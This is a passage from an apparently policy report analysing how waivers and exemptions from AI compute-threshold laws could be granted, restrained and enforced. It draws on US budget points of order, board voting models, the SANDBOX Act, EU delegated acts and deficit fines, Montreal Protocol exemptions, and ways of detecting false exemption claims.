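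The Senate raised the vote needed to waive an UMRA point of order from a simple majority to three-fifths in 2005, lowered it in 2007, raised it again in 2015 and lowered it again in 2021. Senators made only four such points of order up to 2020. The two that succeeded, both against minimum-wage amendments, came in 2005, when a waiver needed 60 votes. In 2009 the Senate waived the point of order against the health care bill by 55 to 44, five votes short of the 60 that the stricter rule would have required. The bill passed with 60 votes the next day, so its supporters might have found five more votes for the waiver. In 2016 the Senate waived a point of order against a bill on Puerto Rico's debt by 85 to 13, enough under either rule.

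State officials say that UMRA deters mandates even though objections rarely succeed. Sponsors have changed bills to bring their cost below the limit, which is some evidence for this. By the end of 2019, only 16 laws with mandates above the limit had passed. But states also complained that Congress had shifted at least $131 billion in costs to them over five years, largely in ways that UMRA doesn't count. The most important of these is placing conditions on federal funding, which the act treats as voluntary.

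### Automatic cuts that never happened

Congress has also tried a rule that takes effect without anyone objecting. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses two scorecards to record how new tax and mandatory-spending laws affect the deficit. One averages the effect over five years and the other over ten, so a law that adds $40 billion to deficits over ten years appears on the ten-year scorecard as $4 billion a year. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming budget year when the session ends, the president must cut spending across the board to cover it.

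No president has ordered these cuts, because Congress keeps changing what the scorecards show. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) totals the amounts for 2010 to 2025. The two columns mostly cover the same laws over different periods, so they shouldn't be added together.

| How Congress kept costs off the scorecards | Five-year scorecard ($ trillion) | Ten-year scorecard ($ trillion) |
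|---|---|---|
| Exclusions for existing policies in the 2010 act | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Emergency designations | 2.09 | 2.04 |
| Exclusions written into later laws | 4.70 | 7.83 |
| Laws that reset the scorecards to zero | 4.88 | 6.85 |
| Total | 12.07 | 17.07 |

Eighty-two measures kept some or all of their effects off the scorecards. Five laws erased existing balances, though the balance erased in 2018 was a net saving. Exceptions that the original act allowed account for less than a quarter of the total on each scorecard, and later laws account for the rest.

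The largest reset followed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of July 2025. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that the president would have to cut $415 billion in fiscal year 2026 unless Congress acted. In November, the law that ended the government shutdown set both scorecards to zero, and OMB (2026) reported in January that no cuts were necessary. A February spending law kept its own effects off the scorecards (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Statutory Estimates of Pay-As-You-Go Legislation* (OMB, 2026), the scorecard for June, shows no balance carried over from earlier sessions.

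Republicans had passed the tax and spending law through reconciliation with a simple majority, but the law made it necessary to reset the scorecards, and that took 60 votes in the Senate. In the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to ‘erase’ $3.4 trillion in deficits*, Romina Boccia of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the reset went into the funding bill for that reason: "It was all about getting those 60 votes". The minority could have blocked the reset, but that would have prolonged the shutdown and then led to cuts to Medicare and other programs.

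The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* argues that the act has still stopped many deficit-financed bills from reaching debate. That may be true, and the totals don't include bills that nobody proposes. But the threat of cuts did not restrain the most expensive laws, perhaps because the cuts would have been so painful that nobody expected them to happen. A compute law that relied on a similarly drastic automatic penalty, such as shutting down every large training run in the country, would have the same weakness.

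### How a majority can set a precedent

A Senate majority that lacks the 60 votes for a waiver can sometimes change what the rule means. The Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order, Rulings, and Appeals in the Senate* explains that senators can appeal a ruling and that a simple majority usually decides the appeal. The chair may also submit the question to the Senate without ruling on it. A majority can then sustain the point of order, though the report adds that ending the debate may take 60 votes. Either way, the result sets a precedent for later cases.

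The Senate did this in May 2025 to cancel EPA's waivers for California. The waivers let the state set stricter vehicle-emission standards than the federal ones, including a phase-out of new gasoline cars. Republicans wanted to use the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn a recent agency rule without needing 60 Senate votes to end debate. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that the waivers were not rules under that act, and the parliamentarian agreed.

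On May 21 Thune, the majority leader, raised points of order of his own and asked the Senate to decide them. Senators established by a simple majority that the fast procedure could apply to actions an agency had submitted to Congress as rules, as EPA had done with the waivers. Thune maintained that this did not overrule the parliamentarian. The next day the Senate voted 51 to 44 for a resolution canceling the waiver for the phase-out of gasoline cars, and President Trump signed it and two others in June.

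In this case the majority used a new precedent to take waivers away, but it could just as easily set one to protect a waiver.

Budget points of order are better protected, because overturning most of the chair's rulings on them takes three-fifths of senators. But this also protects wrong rulings. If the presiding officer ignored the parliamentarian and ruled that a bill complied with the rule, the bill's opponents would need 60 votes to overturn that ruling. Custom is the main safeguard against this. The Congressional Research Service says rulings "invariably" follow the parliamentarian's advice.

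### The 2025 ban on state AI laws

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act also produced the clearest test so far of a point of order in AI policy. The House version, passed 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and systems, with some exceptions. It would have freed developers from the laws with 10²⁶-operation thresholds that California and New York later adopted.

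Because Republicans were using reconciliation, the ban had to satisfy the Byrd rule in the Senate. As a plain prohibition, it was clearly vulnerable under that rule because it restricted what states could do and any effect on federal spending was incidental at best.

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, redrafted the ban as a condition on funding. His first version tied it to a $42 billion federal broadband program, so a state that enforced its AI laws could lose money. This made the ban look like an eligibility criterion for a grant. Under the Byrd rule, a provision can stay in a reconciliation bill if it changes the "terms and conditions" of spending, and the Congressional Research Service says eligibility criteria typically qualify.

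The parliamentarian advised that the redrafted ban could stay. After Democrats objected that it still endangered the existing broadband money, she asked for changes, and Cruz limited the condition to $500 million in new funding. She was stricter with other parts of the bill. The Senate Budget Committee's *More Provisions Violate Byrd Rule in Republicans' "One Big, Beautiful Bill"* (2025) lists tax and health provisions that she advised would need 60 votes.

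The redraft would also have avoided UMRA, which treats a federal law that overrides state law as a mandate but doesn't treat a condition on a grant as one. Avoiding the act would probably have made no difference, since a ban on enforcing laws costs states little money.

The ban failed for political reasons. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties opposed it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with more exceptions, then withdrew her support and proposed removing the ban. Her amendment needed only a simple majority, and the Senate adopted it 99 to 1 early on July 1. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

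The Byrd rule therefore weakened the ban but did not defeat it. Under Cruz's final version, a state could have kept its AI laws by giving up a share of $500 million, which would have been a small loss for California. The rule also gave opponents time to organize while the sponsors negotiated with the parliamentarian. If the Senate had accepted the final text, though, no point of order would have kept it out of the law.

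### A point of order for compute thresholds

Congress could write a similar protection into a law that sets a compute threshold. The following clause is an illustration, modelled on the budget rules:

> 1. It shall not be in order in the House or the Senate to consider a provision that would raise a compute threshold in this Act, change how developers count training compute so that fewer models exceed the threshold, exempt a developer or a class of developers or models, or reduce the penalty for a breach.
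> 2. If the chair sustains an objection, the provision falls and the chamber continues with the rest of the measure.
> 3. The Senate may waive paragraph 1, or overturn a ruling that sustains an objection, only by a vote of three-fifths of all senators. A simple majority may overturn a ruling that rejects an objection.
> 4. It shall not be in order in the House to consider a special rule that waives paragraph 1.

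The words about counting are there because a bill can effectively raise a threshold without changing the number. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶. If a bill required developers to count only pre-training, the model would fall below the threshold.

The chair would need advice on questions such as whether a new definition of fine-tuning lets models escape the threshold. Under the Budget Act, the budget committees supply the estimates used to determine whether a bill breaks a limit. No office has that role for training compute, so the law would have to assign it to one. Otherwise, the parliamentarian would have to make these technical judgments.

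Under Paragraph 2, a successful objection removes only the exemption from a measure. If it stopped the whole measure, a senator who objected to one exemption in a defense bill would hold up the defense budget, and colleagues would quickly waive the rule. Paragraph 3 treats the two kinds of ruling differently so that the 60-vote requirement can't protect a wrong ruling by a friendly chair.

The clause would also obstruct sensible changes. A threshold that covers too many harmless models should be raised, but 41 senators could block the increase. That may be justified for a cap on dangerous models, but it seems excessive for a reporting duty. Opponents could still get around the clause in at least four ways.

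An exemption can pass simply because no one objects. Any one senator can object, but somebody has to notice the exemption first, and a long spending bill can reach the floor within days of its publication. Senators can also waive the clause by unanimous consent. Party leaders who have agreed on a package have good reasons to discourage objections, and developers' rivals might stay quiet because they hope to get exemptions of their own.

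Sixty senators can openly vote to waive the clause. Most bills already need 60 votes to end debate, so a bill devoted to exempting a developer would usually have enough supporters for the waiver too. The clause would matter more when a simple majority could otherwise add an exemption by amendment, or when the exemption was a small part of a bill that most senators wanted. Senators would then have to vote on the exemption separately and in public. The clause would add little in reconciliation, because the Byrd rule already excludes most provisions without a real effect on the budget.

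**A special rule in the House.** Paragraph 4 copies UMRA and would probably work no better. A member could object to the special rule, but if the House followed UMRA's procedure, a simple majority would vote to proceed. If the chair ruled on the objection instead, a majority could overturn the ruling. Opponents in the House could expect at most a short debate and a recorded vote.

A new precedent or a later law could weaken the clause. A majority of senators could decide, as in the California case, that it means less than it appears to. In 2013 a majority used an appeal to reduce the vote needed to end debate on most nominations from 60 to a simple majority, although the text of the standing rule still required three-fifths. The Constitution lets each chamber determine its own rules, so a statute can't stop either chamber from changing these procedures. One Congress also can't stop a later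 one from repealing its laws. Once a bill with an exemption becomes law, members can no longer raise a point of order against it, and courts generally don't strike down a statute because Congress ignored its own procedures.

### Waivers that never reach Congress

A point of order would restrain only legislators, even if it were perfectly enforced. If the FRONTIER Act became law with this clause in it, the Under Secretary of Commerce could still raise the compute threshold by regulation, because no bill would come to the floor. A developer could still decide that its revenue was too low for the heavier duties, and Anthropic and OpenAI could still rewrite their own policies. The point of order also wouldn't stop a sunset, since the duties would end on a date that Congress had already approved.

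If the Under Secretary raised the threshold for everyone, Congress could overturn the regulation under the Congressional Review Act by a simple majority in each chamber. But the president would probably veto the resolution to protect his own administration's decision, and opponents would then need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. A waiver for a single company would be even harder to challenge, because the act excludes rules that apply only to particular parties. The California precedent might help, but only if the agency chose to submit the waiver to Congress as a rule.

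Congress could close this gap by not letting the agency grant exemptions. Every exemption would then require a new law, and the point of order would apply to each bill. But a university with a harmless model would also have to wait for Congress to pass a law and the president to sign it. Congress can't avoid this by keeping the decision for itself, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't overrule an agency's decision in an individual case without passing a law.

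## How do the voting rule and the default outcome change how often waivers are granted?

When an agency or board decides waivers case by case, its most important decision rules are how many members must agree and what happens to a request if they don't decide (the default outcome). A demanding voting rule sharply reduces approvals in theory, but lobbying and repeated applications can cancel the effect. The default outcome can matter even more than the voting rule.

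### Nine members and seven votes

Suppose a board of nine votes on each request, as the governing council of one proposed international agreement on AI might. Each member approves with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The probability that at least k members approve is

P(k or more) = Σ C(9, j) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4⁹⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = 9

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of nine. If a waiver needs seven votes, the probabilities of exactly seven, eight and nine approvals are 0.161, 0.060 and 0.010, which add up to about 0.23.

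| Votes required | One request succeeds | At least one of four independent requests succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

On average, 5.4 members approve a request, so a typical request passes when five votes are required and fails when seven are required, even though the members' views are the same under both rules.

Developers can offset much of the seven-vote rule's effect by reapplying. Each request has a 0.23 chance of success under that rule, so if requests are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.77⁴, or about 0.65. With a fifth request, the chance rises to about 0.73, the same as for a single request under simple majority.

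These figures assume that members decide afresh on each application. If the same people see the same evidence, most will probably vote as they did before, so a fourth application adds little to the chance of a waiver. A later vote is closer to independent when the board's membership has changed or the developer has altered its safeguards. A board can guard against repeated requests by refusing to reopen a case without new evidence, as the EU does for reassessments.

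### When members vote together

Board members rarely decide independently, because they read the same staff report and the same president may have appointed most of them. If all nine always vote alike, the board grants a waiver with probability 0.6 whether the rule requires five votes or nine.

An intermediate case is more realistic. Suppose that half the time all members follow a staff recommendation, which favours the waiver in 60% of cases, and half the time they vote independently. The probability of approval rises from 0.23 to 0.42 under the seven-vote rule and falls from 0.73 to 0.67 under the five-vote rule.

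Lobbying has a different effect because it moves all the votes in one direction. If an industry persuades every member to approve with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, a request that needs seven votes succeeds with probability 0.74, which cancels the whole benefit of requiring seven votes instead of five. That lobbying would be worth a lot of money to a developer that expects to gain $500 million from a waiver.

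A supermajority rule makes it easier for a few determined members to resist. On a nine-member board, three firm opponents can block a waiver that needs seven votes, but it takes five to block one that needs a simple majority. Lawmakers who want this protection should therefore pay as much attention to who appoints the members as to the number of votes required. Three members whom the industry's allies can't appoint or dismiss protect better against waivers than a higher voting requirement on a board that one official controls.

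### When silence counts as approval

So far the rule has stayed in force unless enough members voted to waive it. Suppose instead that a waiver takes effect unless at least seven of the same nine members vote to reject it. That many rejections occur only about 2.5% of the time, so the waiver succeeds 97% of the time instead of 23%. Under simple majority, the default makes no difference if everyone votes, because either approvals or rejections must reach five. Raising the voting requirement makes the default outcome more likely.

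The default also determines the outcome of requests that a board never decides. If a board leaves 30% of requests undecided and approves 23% of the rest, developers obtain waivers for about 16% of all requests when the default is refusal and about 46% when it is approval.

The *SANDBOX Act*, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, leans toward approval. It would let companies apply for waivers of federal agencies' rules in order to test AI products or offer them to consumers for a limited time. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz presents the waivers as a way to remove regulations that hold AI back, with safeguards against health, safety and fraud risks. The bill covers rules and guidance but not statutes. A developer could therefore seek relief from regulations that an agency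 had issued under a compute threshold law, but not from a threshold that Congress had written into the law itself.

A company would apply to the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who would send the application to each agency responsible for a rule. Each agency would have 90 days to answer and could request one 30-day extension. If an agency missed the deadline, the director "shall presume" that it did not object and "may proceed with the application".

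The director may proceed but doesn't have to, so Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, goes further than the text when it calls this an automatic waiver. Under the bill, a waiver also has no effect until the applicant signs a written agreement with both the director and the head of the agency. That clause refers to applications granted by the agency, or by the director on appeal, and it doesn't specify whether an agency that never answered must also sign. If its signature is required, the agency could still stop the waiver by refusing to sign. Otherwise, an understaffed agency could lose control of its own rules, and companies would have a reason to send it more applications than it could read in 90 days.

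An agency that refuses must explain how likely the risks are and why it could not approve part of the application. If it names safeguards that would lead it to approve, the applicant gets 60 days to revise the request and a second review. After a refusal, the applicant can appeal to the director, who may overrule the agency. One application could therefore have three chances of approval. If each had a probability of 0.23 and they were independent, the probability of approval at any stage would be about 0.55.

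The director could also propose waivers himself if he thought they would advance AI in the United States. If an agency rejected a proposal, he would write a statement answering its objections and then rule on that statement himself. Once he obtained such a waiver, any company could apply to use it, which makes it close to an exemption for a whole class.

Waivers would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a total of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and couldn't correct the breach. The bill also defines a health and safety risk narrowly, as one that is "likely to cause" injury, death or a substantial effect on health. A developer could argue that a 1% chance of a catastrophe falls outside this definition.

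Congress could then make the relief permanent. Each year the director would send a list of rules he recommended amending or repealing, based on companies' experience under the waivers, to Congress, which would have 60 legislative days to pass a joint resolution adopting some or all of the changes. In the House, the bill waives all points of order and limits debate to two hours, so a point of order protecting a compute threshold would have no force there. In the Senate, the bill prevents opponents from filibustering the motion to take up the resolution, but it doesn't limit debate afterward, so ending that debate could still take 60 votes. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

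### Changing the EU's threshold

In the EU, by contrast, silence lets a threshold change take effect. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers given to it by a law. According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission must first consult experts from every member state. The act then enters into force unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months.

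Suppose the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommended. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model from the earlier example would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and nobody outside the Commission would have had to vote for the change. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, so not voting has the same effect as voting against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority to object.

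The Commission's power to change the threshold also renews by default. It lasts for five years from August 2024, and then for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council opposes an extension. Either may revoke it at any time, but revocation doesn't undo a change already in force.

This default is easier to defend than the one in the *SANDBOX Act*, an American bill under which silence can advance a company's request. Here, silence has no effect until a public authority has consulted experts and adopted a general rule. The Commission can also lower the threshold this way if better algorithms make smaller models dangerous, which the FRONTIER Act would not let the Under Secretary do. The risk is that industry persuades the Commission to adopt a weaker rule, because opponents would then have to assemble a majority within six months at most.

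### Disapproval after *Chadha*

Congress used to let officials grant waivers while keeping the right to cancel them by a vote of one or both chambers, without the president's approval. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha*, after the House alone had reversed an immigration judge's decision to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country.

Before *Chadha*, 218 of the 435 representatives could cancel a waiver if the statute provided for a one-house veto. Cancelling one now takes a new law, and a president who supports the waiver can veto the bill. If every member votes on the override, 34 senators can keep the waiver in force even when the other 66 and the whole House oppose it.

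For example, the law on national emergencies originally let Congress end an emergency without the president, but after *Chadha* Congress amended it to require a joint resolution. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two-thirds, so the emergency continued.

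A clause that lets Congress "disapprove" an AI waiver within 60 days would therefore give Congress much less control than it appears to. It would still require the agency to publish its decision and give members an occasion to question it, but most waivers would stand.

### The fines that stood unless governments blocked them

The EU's rules on public deficits are a good test of defaults because reformers changed the default in 2011. Member states agreed to keep their yearly deficits below 3% of GDP and their public debt below 60%. If a government exceeds these limits, the Council can open an "excessive deficit procedure" and set a deadline for correcting the problem. Before the reform, a fine took effect only if governments voted for it, and they were reluctant to punish one another.

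The 2011 reform required the Commission to recommend a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP when a euro country had failed to take effective action. The recommendation would stand unless a qualified majority of governments voted against it, a procedure called reverse qualified majority voting. The Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* page defines such a majority as at least 55% of the participating states with at least 65% of their population, excluding the state concerned. The regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union (2011) says that "the role of the Council should be limited" in decisions on sanctions.

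This is the case in the voting model where seven of nine members must vote to reject a fine, so nearly every recommended fine should have stood. Holler and Reiss (2011), economists at Austria's central bank, still doubted that significant penalties would follow, and they were right. *Avoiding the Inappropriate* (Sacher, 2021) examines the cases in which fines had been possible. In 2013 the Council found that Belgium had not taken effective action, but the Commission made no recommendation on a fine. In 2015 the Commission could have started the same process against France but chose not to. A later thesis by Sacher adds Italy in 2018 to these cases.

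Spain and Portugal came closest to being fined. On July 12, 2016, the Council found that neither had taken effective action. Spain's maximum fine would have been roughly €2 billion. According to Gros's *The second death of the Stability Pact* (2016), a proposed fine would have been final unless finance ministers rejected it by a majority of about two-thirds. But the regulation also let the Commission recommend cancelling a fine in exceptional economic circumstances or after a reasoned request from the country. Both countries made requests, the Commission proposed cancellation on July 27, and governments agreed in August, according to EUbusiness' *Spain, Portugal escape EU budget fines* (2016).

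The new voting rule, which reformers had written to make fines harder to block, even helped the two countries avoid them. The Commission proposed a fine of zero, and ministers needed a qualified majority to change that proposal, as Transparency International EU's *Fudging the Eurozone budget rules* explains.

Sacher interviewed 22 officials and concluded that the Commission thought punishment inappropriate and used the flexibility in the rules to avoid it. A fine would have added to the deficit of a country already in difficulty. According to EU Reporter, Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner responsible, called the outcome an "intelligent application" of the rules and said a rigid approach would have been counterproductive. He may have been right about Spain and Portugal in 2016, but the threat of a fine becomes less credible every time the Commission withdraws it.

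Since 2024 the maximum fine has been 0.05% of GDP every six months, so a country would have to defy the Council for two years before paying as much as the old maximum. The Council of the EU listed ten open deficit procedures in July 2026 and mentioned no fines. In January 2025 it told Belgium to end its excessive deficit by 2027, and five months later it extended the deadline to 2029. It has twice found that Romania failed to act, but it can't impose these fines on Romania because the country is outside the euro area. In June 2026 the Commission saw "no reason" to move to the next stage against nine of the ten countries then under the procedure, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries*.

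### The exemptions that shrank to nothing

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, produced the opposite result with methyl bromide, a gas farmers used to kill pests in soil. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it for most purposes by January 2005, and developing countries by 2015. A government could request a critical-use exemption for a purpose that still depended on the gas. These exemptions work as waivers because the parties to the treaty decide each request.

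The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) describes the review. A committee of specialists checks whether the user has a technically and economically feasible alternative and whether existing stocks would be enough. It can question the government, recommend a smaller amount or decline to recommend any. It starts from the amount that the parties last approved, and governments should avoid increases except in unforeseen circumstances. The parties then decide, and if they approve nothing, the ban applies. These are the panel's totals for developed countries, with the 2025 approval taken from the Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Decision XXXVI/8*:

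| Year of use | Tonnes requested | Tonnes approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 18,704 | 16,050 | 86% |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 84% |
| 2011 | 2,928 | 2,343 | 80% |
| 2014 | 484 | 484 | 100% |
| 2017 | 38.3 | 35.1 | 92% |
| 2025 | 2.85 | 2.85 | 100% |

The United States received about 60% of the 2005 total and got its last exemption for 2016. By 2025 only Canada was left, with a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. The provincial government there did not accept the chemical alternatives because of concerns about groundwater. Canada promised not to ask again, and nobody submitted a request in 2026, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026).

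The parties always approved most of what governments requested. For 2005, they approved 86% of the requested tonnage, close to the 84% of recent refinery petitions on which EPA granted full or half relief. The two figures measure different things, but the approval rate is a poor guide to whether waivers are weakening a rule. The amount of methyl bromide fell because governments requested less each year, knowing they would have to justify even the smaller amount again.

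These figures are an imperfect measure of the decline in use, because some users could draw on existing stocks instead of new production. American companies held almost 13,000 tonnes in stock in 2004 and about 3,000 tonnes less a year later. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel warns that a smaller exemption doesn't prove that farmers adopted alternatives, and estimates that unreported stocks may still amount to about 1,000 tonnes.

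A second exemption in the same treaty is the best evidence for annual review. The Protocol exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and for treating goods before shipment, so nobody has to request or renew permission. Reported production for these purposes was 8,935 tonnes in 2024, more than 3,000 times the last critical-use exemption. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel says that several alternatives work at least as well for treatment before shipment, and that many countries struggle to tell the two purposes apart. Some quarantine uses may have no substitute, which would explain part of the difference. But governments have kept using the gas for pre-shipment treatment despite having alternatives, and no annual review requires them to explain why.

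### Why one record is so much better

The number of votes required explains little of the contrast between the Montreal Protocol and the EU. The Protocol's parties decide by consensus in practice. In July 2026, UNEP, the United Nations body that administers the treaty, recorded that a contested committee election might force the first vote in the Protocol's 40 years. Although consensus is about the strictest rule possible, the parties approved most of what governments requested. The EU imposed no fines, even though it had made them very hard to block.

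A more important difference is who had to act first. A farmer who wanted methyl bromide needed a government to apply, supply evidence and win approval before any new production, so delay hurt the applicant. Under the EU's rules, the government had already run its deficit, and enforcement depended on the Commission choosing to recommend a punishment. Reverse voting made a recommendation harder for governments to block but couldn't make the Commission issue one. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, because the duty to hire a verifier never begins if the Under Secretary doesn't license any.

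The other difference, which was not part of the procedures, was whether compliance became easier over time. Chemical companies and researchers developed substitutes for methyl bromide, so exemptions became less valuable every year. But a government with a large deficit has to raise taxes or cut spending, and neither gets easier with time.

Frontier AI is closer to the deficit in this respect, because developers want more compute each year and a rival's progress makes an exception more valuable. A compute cap with annual waivers could copy the treaty's burden of proof, expert review and presumption against increases, and would probably work better than one with open-ended waivers. But requests would not decline on their own as they did for methyl bromide, so the reviewers would have to refuse more of them.

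### The cost of strict rules

Strict voting rules also block waivers that a board should grant. Suppose a nine-member board receives 100 requests for harmless models and 10 for dangerous ones, and each member approves a harmless model with probability 0.8 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3.

| Votes required | Harmless models approved | Dangerous models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | 1.0 |
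| 7 | 74 | 0.04 |

Requiring seven votes prevents about one dangerous approval but refuses about 24 more harmless models. It is worthwhile only if wrongly approving a model does more than about 25 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one. That is probably true for waivers from a cap meant to prevent catastrophes, but it isn't true for waivers from a reporting duty.

The same problem affects the threshold itself. If every change needs a supermajority, a threshold that has become too high or too low may stay that way for years. The EU avoids this by using delegated acts, but that requires trusting the Commission. A legislature that doesn't want to trust one agency that much could let the agency's board lower a cap by simple majority but require more votes to raise it, though the board would then find it hard to reverse a reduction made by mistake.

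Refusal by default lets an agency defeat a good application by ignoring it. Cruz's bill addresses this problem by treating silence as approval, but that is dangerous when the waiver concerns a model that nobody can recall. A court could instead order a late agency to decide within a fixed time, with the rule in force until it does. The applicant would get an answer, and the agency would still have to examine the model before waiving the rule.

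## How could a breach or a false claim of exemption be detected?

A waiver board sees only the developers that apply to it, so if a developer exempts itself or hides a training run, the authority has to discover the case and then prove it. Most of the available evidence comes from developers themselves, but companies that sell chips or rent out computing power hold evidence that is harder for a developer to fake. A US export rule of November 2026 requires many of these companies to collect it.

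### What an enforcer has to prove

An authority has to establish who ran the training, how much compute it took, and whether the developer's reason for claiming an exemption was true.

A developer can rent chips through a reseller or pay another company to train its model, so the company that rents the chips may not be the one that ends up with the model. To measure the compute used for a model, investigators have to work out which chip hours went into it and add them up. Even a perfect count would not expose a false claim about revenue or use, so they have to check claims of exemption separately, and the evidence they need depends on the exemption. Audited accounts can disprove a claim that revenue is below $500 million, and investigators can run a model to test a claim that it only transcribes speech. To disprove a claim that a model is only a research prototype, they would need records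 of who used it and for what.

### Records that companies already keep

Current frontier-model laws depend on developers' own reports. Only the developer knows some of the facts, such as how many tokens it trained on and which runs failed. But a company that decides a rule doesn't cover it sends no report, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on the figures that developers do send. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider and evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, but it has to know that the model exists first.

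Data-centre operators know how many chips each customer used and for how long, because they charge for them. Suppose a developer reports 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the American threshold of 10²⁶, but its cloud company billed it for 100 million H100-hours over the same months. At full speed those chips would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 40% utilisation about 1.4 × 10²⁶. The report could still be true if the developer ran the chips at 22% utilisation, or spent many of the hours on experiments and on serving customers. The bill gives the authority a good reason to ask for the logs, though it doesn't prove a breach.

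This check fails when the developer owns the data centre, as several of the largest do, because the developer being checked then keeps the records. When a developer rents from several companies, each may have records of only part of its compute use, so someone has to combine their figures.

Chip sellers' records show where large clusters could be. A January 2026 export rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The seller's accounts are enough to check this limit. The rule also requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, but those accounts don't show whether it does. Sales records also become less useful as chips are resold.

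Governments can compare these records with electricity use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 needs a little over a kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 30,000 would draw more than 30 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but one of 760 would draw about one megawatt and could easily go unnoticed in a large data centre. Electricity readings also can't show whether the chips are being used for training or for other heavy workloads.

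### Auditors, evaluators and employees

An outside auditor can compare a developer's compute records with its bills and question its engineers. The proposed FRONTIER Act would require annual audits of large developers and more frequent assessments of the largest. An auditor who visits once a year and reads the documents the company provides may miss a project that nobody mentions.

An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with roughly the same access as an AI company's employees, would have a better chance of detecting a breach or a false claim of exemption. The evaluator could see which jobs are running on the company's clusters and attend the meetings where staff plan the next training run. The evaluator might also learn why the company decided that a rule did not apply to it, which would help distinguish an honest mistake from a pretext. However, some of that reasoning would probably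 be in its lawyers' advice, which the company could keep confidential.

None of the laws covered so far requires a developer to admit an embedded evaluator. A company that admits one voluntarily sets the terms and can end the arrangement. Access also gives an evaluator no power over the company. Outside testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether its Astra model was safe, but they could not stop the release. To be useful for enforcement, an evaluator would need access to every cluster, a right to report breaches directly to the authority, and protection from dismissal by the company.

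Employees may know about a breach before any outsider does. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report violations to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs or an accountant who knows the company's revenue may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law may protect them.

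A reward could encourage more employees to come forward, but it would have to be large. Under American securities law, whistleblowers can receive up to 30% of the money collected. The same share of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be $300,000, which is little compensation for ending a career at a frontier developer.

### Limits built into chips

Chips could also produce evidence. In one proposed design, a secure part of each chip counts the chip's operations and signs the total with a cryptographic key that never leaves the chip. The owner regularly sends these signed totals to the authority, which checks the signatures and adds up the figures. If no total arrives for a chip on the sales register, the authority knows which owner to ask about it.

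Other designs would prevent a breach instead of recording it. A chip might slow down unless its owner renews a digital licence, or block connections to more than a set number of other chips without permission. An authority could then enforce a cap without catching the developer afterwards.

No current frontier-model law depends on on-chip mechanisms, and they would take years to matter because the chips already in use would keep working without them. An owner with enough skill and physical access to a chip might disable the counter. A count of operations also doesn't show whether the chip was training a model or answering customers' questions, or whose model it was. If an authority can switch off chips remotely, a hacker who steals its keys could also do so.

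### Deciding which operations count

Investigators can turn chip-hours into a figure for training compute only if the rule defines what to count. Distillation is the hardest case. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a "teacher" model with a trillion parameters, has it write 2 trillion tokens of text, and trains a small "student" model on that text with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

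2 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

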